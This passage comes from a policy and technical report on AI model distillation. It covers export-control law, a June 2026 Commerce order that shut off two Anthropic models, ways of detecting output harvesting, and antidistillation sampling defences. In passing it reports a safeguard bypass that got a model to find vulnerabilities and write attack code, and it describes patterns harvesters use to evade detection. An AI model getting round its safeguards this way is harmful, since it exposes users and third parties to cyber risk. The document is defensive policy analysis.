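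Technology and software also fall outside the regulations once they are published, meaning that the public can get them and share them without restriction. Publishing through a public website, a library or a subscription open to any buyer is enough. A related exclusion covers the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. A result loses this exclusion if a company decides to keep it secret, and the exclusion does not cover controlled technology that researchers receive for their work.

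An item can be subject to the regulations and still not need a licence. Exporters label ordinary items that are not on the list "EAR99" and can send them to most buyers without one. They need a licence only if the buyer or purpose is forbidden, for instance if the buyer is on the Entity List of restricted foreign organisations. Some of these rules apply to any item. An explainer from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, describes "catch-all" controls on exports that would help someone build missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An exporter breaks them by exporting without a licence while knowing that the item will be used this way, or that it is highly likely to be.

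The deemed-export rule dates from 1994. Its rationale is that working in a laboratory is an effective way to pick up sensitive technical information, which is close to the Bucy report's view that teaching transfers more than products do. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a "release" also occurred when someone applied abroad personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States. BIS dropped that wording in 2016.

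Critics had wanted larger changes. In 2007 the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which Commerce had set up under the former aerospace executive Norman Augustine, concluded that the rule no longer served its purpose and should be replaced with stronger protection for a much shorter list of technologies. It also wanted officials to consider a person's wider ties and past activities, because the latest passport is weak evidence of loyalty. BIS still goes by the most recent citizenship or residency. The State Department counts every citizenship a person has held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, so it could treat a Chinese engineer who became a Canadian citizen as both Chinese and Canadian, while BIS would treat the engineer as Canadian.

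### Five cases

The table applies these definitions to five ways in which capability might pass from an American model to a foreign developer.

| Case | Technology or software? | Published? | Exported or released? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company gives a foreign employee in the US its model's weights | Yes, probably technology | No | Yes, a deemed export | Only if a list entry or an order covers those weights |
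| A model sends controlled missile data to a user in China | Yes, under State Department rules | Not if the model has put together something new | Yes | Yes |
| A foreign developer collects ordinary coding answers for training | The code is software; much of the rest is neither | No | Yes, for code | Normally not |
| Someone posts a synthetic dataset for anyone to copy | Possibly | Yes | Irrelevant | No |
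| A foreign developer downloads an open-weight teacher | Yes | Yes | Irrelevant | No |

Weights are the easiest case, because they are what a competitor would need to run the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself". BIS also classed weights as technology when it tried to control them in 2025, so a company that lets an Indian engineer in California copy its weights has probably made a deemed export to India. One could still object that weights resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the deemed-export rule exempts. Even if the copying is a deemed export, it needs a licence only if a control covers the weights, and none does for most commercial models.

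The law clearly can apply to the missile case, but the case is harder than it looks. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* says the legal definitions depend on what the information is for, not on who or what produced it. The Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote the article, asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of weapon. Working with a specialist in the State Department's rules, it judged that, for at least one category, every model gave information that would probably need a licence, though nobody built anything to check whether the information was right.

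The article argues that the company running the model is the exporter, since it decides who gets access and what safeguards apply. Civil liability is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model. The company might respond that the answer only repeated published facts, which is a good defence for a textbook equation but a weaker one for a design the model assembled from scattered sources. An answer also does not become "published" just because anyone could have asked the question, since only one customer receives it.

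A company also has to know each user's nationality and location. The same information might require no licence for a Canadian in Canada, require a deemed-export licence for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. A laboratory can manage this for its own staff by checking their nationality and logging their use of unreleased models, which often lack the public version's safeguards. Defence companies and universities already do this under technology control plans, but a company offering a public chatbot has no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

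Distillation mostly involves the third case. Suppose a developer abroad asks an American company's model for a program that sorts invoices. The reply contains source code, so the company has exported software, but the software is classified as EAR99 and almost anyone may receive it. The accompanying explanation may not even count as technology. Training a rival model is not a forbidden purpose, and the law applies to each export separately, so a developer could request ten million such programs without any of the exports needing a licence.

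The last two cases are outside the regulations because the material is published. If a customer posts a million of Claude's answers on a public website, the dataset is probably still "published" even though Anthropic's terms forbid using the answers to build a competing model, because the terms don't restrict their circulation. With an open-weight teacher, the student's developer can generate the answers on its own computers, so nothing needs to leave the United States after the first download. The government could still act against Americans who help with a forbidden use, and CSET notes that controls on such help apply even when the underlying technology is open-source or entirely foreign. But these controls concern weapons and military intelligence, and would not stop an American from helping a foreign company build a better coding assistant.

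### Why remote use was not an export

The cases above concern what an answer contains. Commerce's order to Anthropic concerned access to the model, regardless of what it answered, and for years the department had treated that kind of access as outside its rules. BIS published advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises them as saying that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, and much of the cloud industry had relied on them.

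An AI model behind an API fits that description quite well, because the customer gets text but no weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites BIS's 2016 explanation that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

Commerce could answer that models differ from other cloud software because customers can train a student model on a model's answers. Customers of an online spreadsheet can't use its results to build an equally good spreadsheet program. The article argues that the possibility of distillation still shouldn't make access to a model count as a release of it, because the deemed-export rule exempts object code even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

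The analogy works for foreign users in the United States but is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. Even so, an export requires something to leave, and an API sends out only answers. In the experiments with taught students, answers usually closed only part of the gap between student and teacher.

A passage on software keys that BIS added in December 2024 may give Commerce a better argument. A key that lets someone use a program needs the same licence as the program, and an API key is arguably such a key. But the passage seems to be written for cases where the program itself has also been exported, and the passage was not one of the two grounds in the letter to Anthropic.

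The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in January, controlled exports of AI model weights but did not restrict access to the models. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, to any country. Published weights were exempt. BIS focused on weights because, it argued, a model's architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct.

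This rule would have done little about distillation. A foreign-made model could count as controlled if someone had fine-tuned it from controlled weights, but a student trained on a teacher's answers has weights of its own. It would also have to pass the threshold. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, took

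6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

or about a thirtieth of the limit.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The rule's status is unclear. Some lawyers describe it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it, and the official regulations still contained one of its provisions on weights in April 2026. In practice, no general control on model weights was in force when Anthropic released its next models.

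### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected cybersecurity defenders. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power.

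The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, by then the White House's former AI adviser, said that it gave access to something usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the bypass exposed only routine defensive work. In its own tests, weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, an official applying the added-risk test would have had little reason to act.

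On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Commerce uses these letters to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for specified exports, and has often used them to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. This one required a licence before Anthropic could export either model anywhere or give any foreign person access to it, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

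Reuters, which saw the letter, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that officials acted because they feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

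Fear of distillation may also have contributed to the order, but the evidence is thin. Hoefer mentions a report that officials were worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos and might distil or reverse-engineer it. The report has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody in the government raised the issue. The order is therefore not an established example of export law being used against distillation.

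The Commerce Department first relaxed the licence requirement on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter from Lutnick, which exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its account, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It had also committed to working with the government on standards for releasing models.

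Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. It restored access to Mythos 5 only for the approved American organisations while it discussed wider access with the government. Anthropic's privacy policy now allows it to collect customers' citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer takes to be a response to the order.

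### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick cited two powers. The 2018 act lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The BIS regulations also let the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

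The second power allows Commerce to require a licence for an export, but not to treat something as an export when it isn't one under the regulations. If remote use isn't an export, the letter could validly cover the weights and perhaps some answers, but not a customer in Toronto asking for help with a contract. The power is also tied to particular countries, whereas the order covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about China and Russia, but finds no precedent for a requirement that broad.

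The act requires an interagency and public notice process before Commerce uses the first power to identify an emerging technology. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had carried out that process and whether other models had the same abilities (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said there had been no interagency review because an is-informed letter doesn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of the second power, but it doesn't explain how Commerce could use the first through a letter without the steps Congress attached to it.

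Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the government's legal framework is at least plausible on its face. He suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information necessary to build cyberattack equipment or software that the regulations already cover. This reading avoids the problem of remote access, because the answer reaches the customer. But Commerce imposed the licence requirement on the models and did not identify which controlled items their answers would help anyone build. A ban on all access then has to rest on the risk that Anthropic's filters would let dangerous answers through, and the two sides disagreed about that risk.

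It seems doubtful that Anthropic could have avoided the deemed-export rules by arguing that Fable 5 was "published" because anyone could subscribe to it, though Harvard Law Review's article describes that argument as plausible. The published exclusion is for information that people can freely pass on, and no subscriber could pass on the model. Not everyone could subscribe either, because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

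Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in court, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion is an American company with staff in Canada, and it had built its product on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, asking the judge to vacate the order and saying it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and that Fable's outputs were "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects. The second argument is probably weaker, because Commerce did not rely on that law.

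By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a ruling. Legion got Fable 5 back a week after it sued, so the court may decide there is nothing left to resolve. Courts sometimes continue with such a case if the government could easily repeat what it did. Kessler helped Legion on this point by telling the House committee that BIS could restrict the models of companies that skip the government's voluntary pre-release review. But Cremean finds that courts generally uphold agencies' decisions on exports, so the case would be hard to win even if it continued.

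Congress could settle the matter by changing the law. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS power over remote access to items subject to its regulations. Critics of the order take the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power, though legislators also pass laws to remove doubt. The bill was pending at the end of June, and there was no sign by early December that it had become law.

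### Nationality and the sum of harmless answers

Even with clear legal authority, a rule based on nationality would be a crude way to stop distillation, because almost no foreign users are training a rival model. If a provider had 50 million foreign users, the nearly 25,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba would be about one in 2,000. The June order also locked out users who were not distilling models, such as Legion's Canadian staff and, for two weeks, researchers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards.

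The rule would also fail to cover some people it should. An American citizen who collects answers for a foreign laboratory is not a foreign person, and neither is a company incorporated in the United States, whoever owns it. Sending the collected answers abroad would be an export, but it would need no licence if the answers were ordinary code. The campaigns that Anthropic described came through resellers and false accounts, so an account holder's stated nationality would often have been useless.

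The deeper problem is that answers that need no licence individually can together transfer a lot of capability. By the earlier estimate, Alibaba's exchanges with Claude contained at least 57.6 billion tokens, enough to teach a student model a good deal about coding, yet perhaps none of the answers would have needed a licence. The regulations have a method for adding up American content in foreign technology, which for most destinations ignores controlled content worth no more than 25% of the total. But it counts only content that is already controlled, so uncontrolled answers add nothing to the count, even if there are millions of them.

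Under the US executive order on classified information, officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. Export law could adopt the same approach, but it would be hard to apply to model outputs. Unlike a government compiling its own files, a provider can consider together only the requests it can link to one customer. It will also have sent most of the answers before the collection is large enough to matter.

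Commerce could instead put frontier models on its control list, and Mayer Brown suggests it might do so through a temporary category for new technologies. Information "required" to produce such a model would then be controlled technology, and a large enough set of training answers might qualify. But officials would have to show that the answers were peculiarly responsible for getting the student to the controlled level, like methods D and E in the 400 MHz example. The answers would fail that test if answers from a free open-weight model would have got the student to the same level. Making this comparison is almost the same as calculating leakage, and nobody has yet published the result for a commercial model.

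The Remote Access Security Act would avoid much of this, because if access itself needs a licence, it doesn't matter whether a given answer is harmless. The Act would still apply only to models that Commerce had chosen to control, and Cremean points out that before controlling an emerging technology, the government must consider whether other countries are developing it and whether the control would work. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 make a control harder to justify on both counts. A licence requirement that depends on who the customer is also works only as well as the provider knows its customers. In June 2026, Anthropic knew so little about its customers that it had to cut off everyone.

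## Screening customers and detecting the harvesting of outputs

Knowing its customers better would also help a provider stop unauthorized distillation, whatever export law requires. The provider can check who opens an account, limit how much the account uses, and look for signs of harvesting (the bulk collection of answers to train another model). It can then link related accounts, confirm its suspicions, respond, and warn other companies. Together, Anthropic's February 2026 post and the September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend most of these steps. The main difficulty is that harvesters are rare and closely resemble some of a provider's best customers.

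### Checking identities and limiting use

Anthropic's ban on customers in China extends to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so Anthropic has to find out who owns a business customer as well as where the customer is. After the campaigns it described in February, it tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. These routes are probably attractive because they are meant for people without much of a track record. Stricter checks are hardest on honest students and new companies, who have few documents to show.

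An identity check is also of little use if the provider sees only an intermediary. NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of resellers that get around regional restrictions, and say that some third-party services automatically hide details about the user. A provider can require its official resellers to check their customers, but it can't impose this on unauthorized resellers, whose accounts may be in the names of real people who would pass an identity check.

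The next step is to limit volume. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, traffic on the scale of a large company, and accounts with far more usage than is normal for their subscription. The last sign matters because a flat monthly fee makes heavy use cheap. According to the agencies, Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

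A limit on each account would probably have done little to stop the largest known campaign. The traffic that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, divided by the number of accounts and by 45 days, comes to

28.8 million ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

A programmer working with an agent can get through that many in a single task, so a limit low enough to stop the average account would also have stopped a lot of ordinary programming. Some of the accounts may have been far busier than average, and a limit would have caught those. A more generous limit still has some value, because it makes a harvester open and pay for more accounts.

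### What harvesting looks like

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Anyone might send such a prompt once, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic therefore looks for heavy traffic in a few areas, repetitive prompts, and subjects that are especially valuable for training. It has also built classifiers, programs that sort traffic automatically, to recognise attempts to draw out a model's reasoning.

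The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit set up by leading AI companies, describes further patterns in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). A harvester may submit a chain of reasoning and ask the model to criticise and improve it, or ask the model to grade an answer and explain its method in full. The Forum acknowledges that each method it describes also has harmless uses, which makes detection technically very difficult.

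Links between accounts are often better evidence of harvesting than the prompts. Anthropic noticed that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated bursts. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies also mention similar registration details and frequent switching between models. Once a provider links a thousand accounts that each send 26 requests a day, it can examine 26,000 requests together, which makes a repeated template much easier to see.

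Each sign has an ordinary explanation too:

| Sign | Why it suggests harvesting | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new account runs at its limit from the first day | The user wants data and has no need to try the product out | A company is moving a finished product from another provider |
| An account uses far more than is normal for its subscription | Several people or a program may share it | A programmer leaves agents running all day |
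| Thousands of prompts follow one template | Someone is filling a training set | A law firm is summarising its contracts, or a researcher is running a benchmark |
| Prompts ask for the reasoning behind finished answers | Written reasoning makes good training material | An auditor wants to check the answers |
| Many accounts share payment details and busy periods | One operator has divided up the work | They belong to the staff of one company |

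eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) likewise warns that large business customers can produce some of the same signals, so volume alone can't establish bad intent.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are harvesting. Its detector catches 95% of the harvesters and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. (No provider has published its real error rates, so these numbers are invented.) Then

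true alarms = 95% × 1,000 = 950

false alarms = 1% × 999,000 = 9,990

share of alarms that are right = 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

A detector that sounds very accurate therefore raises about ten false alarms for each correct one, because innocent accounts outnumber harvesters by 999 to one. If only 500 accounts were harvesting, fewer than 5% of the alarms would be correct. If the provider runs the test every month and the errors fall at random, about 11% of innocent customers will be falsely flagged at least once within a year.

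The provider can run a second check on the 10,940 flagged accounts. If this check correctly identifies 90% of the harvesters among them, its value depends on how many innocent accounts it also labels as harvesters.

| Stage | Harvesters flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Second check wrongly confirms 5% | 855 | 500 | 63% |
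| Second check wrongly confirms 50% | 855 | 4,995 | 15% |

The 5% figure is realistic only if the second check uses new evidence, such as payment records or proof of what the customer's business does. If the first check flagged a law firm for sending thousands of similar prompts, a reviewer who looks only at the prompts will probably make the same mistake. Both versions of the second check also clear 95 harvesters that the first check caught, so the provider misses 145 of the 1,000 in total. At ten minutes per flagged account, the review takes about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of one person's time.

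Judging linked accounts as a group can help even more. If 20 innocent accounts share payment details and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance that three or more are flagged is about 0.1%. In a group of 20 harvesting accounts, the same detector would flag about 19. But colleagues at one company often use the same templates for the same work, so their false flags tend to occur together, and the real error rate for groups will be higher than 0.1%.

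### What to do about a flagged account

If the provider closed every account that the first check flagged, it would lose more than ten innocent customers for each harvester it removed. A weak suspicion justifies a milder response, such as a lower limit or a request for more identification. An honest customer can then clear up the mistake, but a harvester also learns that the provider has noticed.

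Closing accounts one at a time achieves little. Anthropic says that when it bans an account in one of these networks, a new one replaces it, and the agencies say that some operators automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks them. It is probably better for the provider to wait until it has identified a whole group of accounts and then close them together, although the harvester keeps collecting answers in the meantime. Early detection is still very useful. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic could still deny it part of the data.

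The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected harvesters receive without telling them, but informing legitimate researchers of any change. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false alarm would then leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. This objection is strong when nine alarms in ten are false, but much weaker after a good second check. SecureWorld adds that the published advice may make any heavy user wonder whether their answers have got worse.

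### What detection misses

All these methods look for bulk collection, but a useful training set can be small. Kopiczko and colleagues' student models learned a great deal about operating apps from only 270 of GPT-5.6 Luna's task records. One account could collect that many without standing out. Detection is more likely to catch a company that wants billions of tokens across many skills, and harvesting on that scale matters more for a general-purpose model.

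Customers can also pass on answers they obtained honestly. If a software company sells a year of its conversations with Claude to a data broker, Anthropic will have seen only ordinary software work. Usage monitoring can't detect the sale, because it happens after the answers have left the provider's servers. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) describes direct harvesting as perhaps simple to stop, but buying other people's conversations as a more elusive route.

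Screening can also flag legitimate research and evaluation. The requests that Allouah and colleagues sent to three commercial models for their experiments would have looked like harvesting to a provider, and technically they were. Independent testers also send thousands of similar questions and repeat them many times. A provider could register known researchers in advance, but it would then be choosing who may test its products, and an unknown researcher with an awkward question might struggle to get on the list.

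### Privacy and exclusion

To link accounts, a provider has to compare payment details, network addresses and the content of prompts, which may include medical notes or a company's unreleased code. It also has to keep this information long enough to see a pattern. A business that chose the provider for its confidentiality has some reason to object, even if only software scans most of the prompts.

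Excluding customers by nationality or ownership is cheaper than monitoring what they do but, like the June order, it mostly shuts out people who are not distilling anything. Ownership is weak evidence on its own and more useful alongside other signs. For example, ownership combined with thousands of templated prompts might justify a closer look.

A provider can reduce these burdens by requiring documents only from heavy users and accounts that want access to its riskiest models, which would exempt most students. But the accounts linked to Alibaba averaged 26 exchanges a day, so many of them might also have stayed below the usage threshold. Providers therefore need to combine light checks at sign-up with some monitoring afterwards.

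### Sharing warnings with rivals

A campaign spread across several providers may look small to each of them. The agencies therefore want AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum.

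A CNAS list quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* includes account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts among the information that would be useful for companies to share. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can compare hashes to find out whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. Ordinary hashes match only identical texts, so they could miss prompts like those Anthropic describes, which were variations on a template. If one provider shares an unconfirmed suspicion, an innocent customer could lose access to several models at once, so companies should share only information that has passed a second check.

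The current arrangement has gaps. Just Security lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No start-ups belong, and neither does SpaceXAI, although the agencies name its Grok models among those that Chinese companies harvested. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, testified that competition law had forced members into "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and they had not discussed how to counter it.

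Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, which makes them cautious about cooperating. Warning each other that a network address belongs to a fraudster carries little risk, but an agreement by three companies to refuse the same customer is riskier because it could look like a boycott. An article in Just Security accepts that existing law presumably allows some sharing about security risks, but says that company lawyers can't be sure how much. Officials withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and an official opinion on a particular plan often takes months. The article probably overstates the role of competition law a little, since rivals also have commercial reasons to keep customer information to themselves, as it briefly concedes.

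Cybersecurity companies once had the same worry. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that competition law did not prevent companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. Companies still feared private lawsuits and state law, so Congress passed an explicit exemption in 2015. It will lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Just Security argues that the exemption doesn't cover the new AI risks. Sokhansanj suggests official guidance modelled on it, or a narrow new law, and wants the government to help identify networks of false accounts.

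In July 2026, four members of Congress, two from each party, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information or help one another against distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that poses a significant threat to national security. To rely on the protection, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address such risks. The Just Security article supports the bill, which its writers helped develop.

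The bill would also protect companies that agree to delay a model, which is far more contentious because customers lose when rivals agree to hold back products. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried in September to add an exemption to a defence bill. By October the Trump administration was calling the AI companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That exemption would have allowed companies to coordinate a slowdown of AI development. ASIS International reported that in April the administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. The two positions are consistent, since exchanging details of fraudulent accounts gives companies much less power over the market than agreeing when to release their models.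 An exemption limited to sharing those details would be easier to defend.

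## Making outputs less useful for training

A provider that can't reliably tell harvesters from customers can instead change the answers it sends. It can show less of the model's reasoning or word its answers so that a student model learns poorly from them. It can also put a statistical mark in the text and look for it later in a competitor's model. All of these measures can make the product worse for honest customers, sometimes about as much as they hurt the harvester.

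### Showing less of the reasoning

The simplest defence is to keep the reasoning trace on the provider's servers and send only a summary or the final answer. Full traces are rich training material. A small model trained on them went from about 3% to over 50% on school arithmetic. Allouah and colleagues found that student models learned less from summaries than from full traces, and generally least from bare answers. The students still improved when trained on summaries, so summarising reduces leakage but doesn't stop it.

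Hiding or summarising a model's reasoning trace makes its work harder to check. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, and an auditor wants to know whether an applicant's postcode influenced a refusal. A full trace might include a step that uses the postcode, which a summary might leave out. A bare "refuse" gives the auditor no reasoning to examine. The auditor could submit thousands of invented applications that differ only in the postcode, but to the provider this would look a lot like harvesting. A trace is imperfect evidence, because the written reasoning can differ from how the model reached its answer, but it gives the auditor specific steps to check.

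A provider could show full traces only to auditors it has approved. That would preserve much of the traces' value for auditing, but it has the same drawback as registering researchers in advance.

### Choosing words that teach badly

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, count hidden and summarised reasoning among the costs of distillation. Their alternative is to show the trace but change how the teacher picks its words, so that the answer stays correct and the text harms any student that trains on it. The teacher picks each token with probability proportional to

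exp( log p_teacher(token) ÷ τ + λ · Δ(token) )

The first term is the teacher's ordinary preference for the token, and τ is the temperature, which controls how randomly the teacher writes. Δ estimates the damage to a student from training on the token. The number λ sets the strength of the defence, and at λ = 0 the teacher writes as usual.

The provider doesn't know which student a harvester will train, so it estimates the damage on a proxy, a small model that stands in for the student:

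Δ(token) = [ log p_worse(token) − log p_proxy(token) ] ÷ ε

Here "worse" refers to a second copy of the proxy. To make it, the provider finds the direction of change in the proxy's weights that raises its error on a chosen task fastest, then moves the weights a small distance ε in that direction. If the worse copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original does, Δ is positive, because training on that token would push the original towards the worse copy. The provider has to find the direction only once, and each new token then takes one extra calculation with each copy.

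The following example, with invented numbers and τ = 1, shows what happens as the defence gets stronger.

| Next token | Teacher's own probability | λ · Δ | Probability with the defence | Probability with λ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "then" | 60% | −0.5 | 35% | 6% |
| "next" | 39.99% | +0.5 | 64% | 31% |
| "fiber" | 0.01% | +5 | 1% | 63% |

The teacher mostly swaps one sensible word for another at the lower setting, but at the higher setting a nonsense word becomes the most likely choice.

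Savani and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student. The teacher still answered 70% of problems correctly, but training on its traces left the student worse at the task than before. When they got the same effect by only raising the sampling temperature, the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

Accuracy doesn't measure all of the harm to the outputs, though, because it depends only on the final answer. In one sample output, from a setting where the teacher scored 82%, a correct solution to a problem about a girl saving for a wallet ends by calling her "Stingy Betty". In another, from a setting where it scored about 71%, the answer to a question about a painter's sales repeats the word "fiber" several times and apologises that the model can't help with sales calculations, before giving a correct solution. The scoring counts this as a success,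 but a paying customer might reasonably find the answer unacceptable. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), which proposes a newer defence, acknowledges that unnatural traces make a model less useful to legitimate users.

### When the student adapts

The student in that test trained equally on every trace it received. A real developer would pay more attention to the good ones. Allouah and colleagues therefore treat distillation as a game in which the teacher moves first. It chooses how to alter its outputs, but they can't stray from its normal ones by more than a budget ε (a different ε from the one above). The student then decides how much weight to give each output, within a budget ρ of its own. If v is the amount that training on an output helps the student, the value of the game is

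minimum over the teacher's choices within ε of [ maximum over the student's choices within ρ of average v ]

For any fixed choice by the student, the teacher does best to multiply the normal probability of each output by exp(−λv), where v measures how instructive the output is. This makes the most instructive outputs rarer. The student does best to give more weight to the outputs with the highest v. Antidistillation sampling is roughly this teacher strategy, using a proxy model's training gradient to measure v.

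Measuring v by how much likelier the teacher finds an output than the proxy does gives a cheaper defence, called product of experts:

probability ∝ p_teacher^(1 − γ) × p_proxy^γ

Suppose only two words are possible, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 90% while the proxy gives each 50%. With γ = 0.65, the first word's probability falls to 68%. The defence reduces the teacher's confidence wherever it is much higher than a small model's, which is a drawback because customers are often paying for that extra confidence.

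Allouah and colleagues tested both defences on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH), with an ordinary student and one that adapted. The last column shows how long the teacher took to write its answers compared with an undefended teacher.

| Test and defence | Teacher | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1.0× |
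| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling appears to lower the accuracy of a student trained on the teacher's outputs by 23 points, but by only about 5 if the student adapts. The teacher's own accuracy also falls by about 5 points, so honest customers lose about as much accuracy as someone using the outputs to train a student that adapts.

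The defences look better on MATH, where the teacher loses less than two points. The control student, which saw only questions and answers, scored 11.3%. The adaptive student scored about 4 points higher than that with undefended traces, and either defence cuts this gain to around 2 points. But scores vary enough between training runs that much of this difference could be noise. The adaptive student also only reweighted the traces it already had, and a developer that could choose new questions as well might recover more of the gain.

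The slowdown would probably be smaller for a frontier model, because a 3-billion-parameter proxy adds little computation relative to that of a very large teacher. But changing the proxy can require retuning λ. With a proxy half the size and the same λ, antidistillation sampling cut the teacher's GSM8K accuracy to 21%. Retuning λ restored it to 82%.

They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the traces from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify and check each step. Traces from product of experts got more high scores than those from antidistillation sampling, some of which contained long runs of the word "raid". A person who rated 30 of the traces without knowing which defence had produced them largely agreed with Claude's scores.

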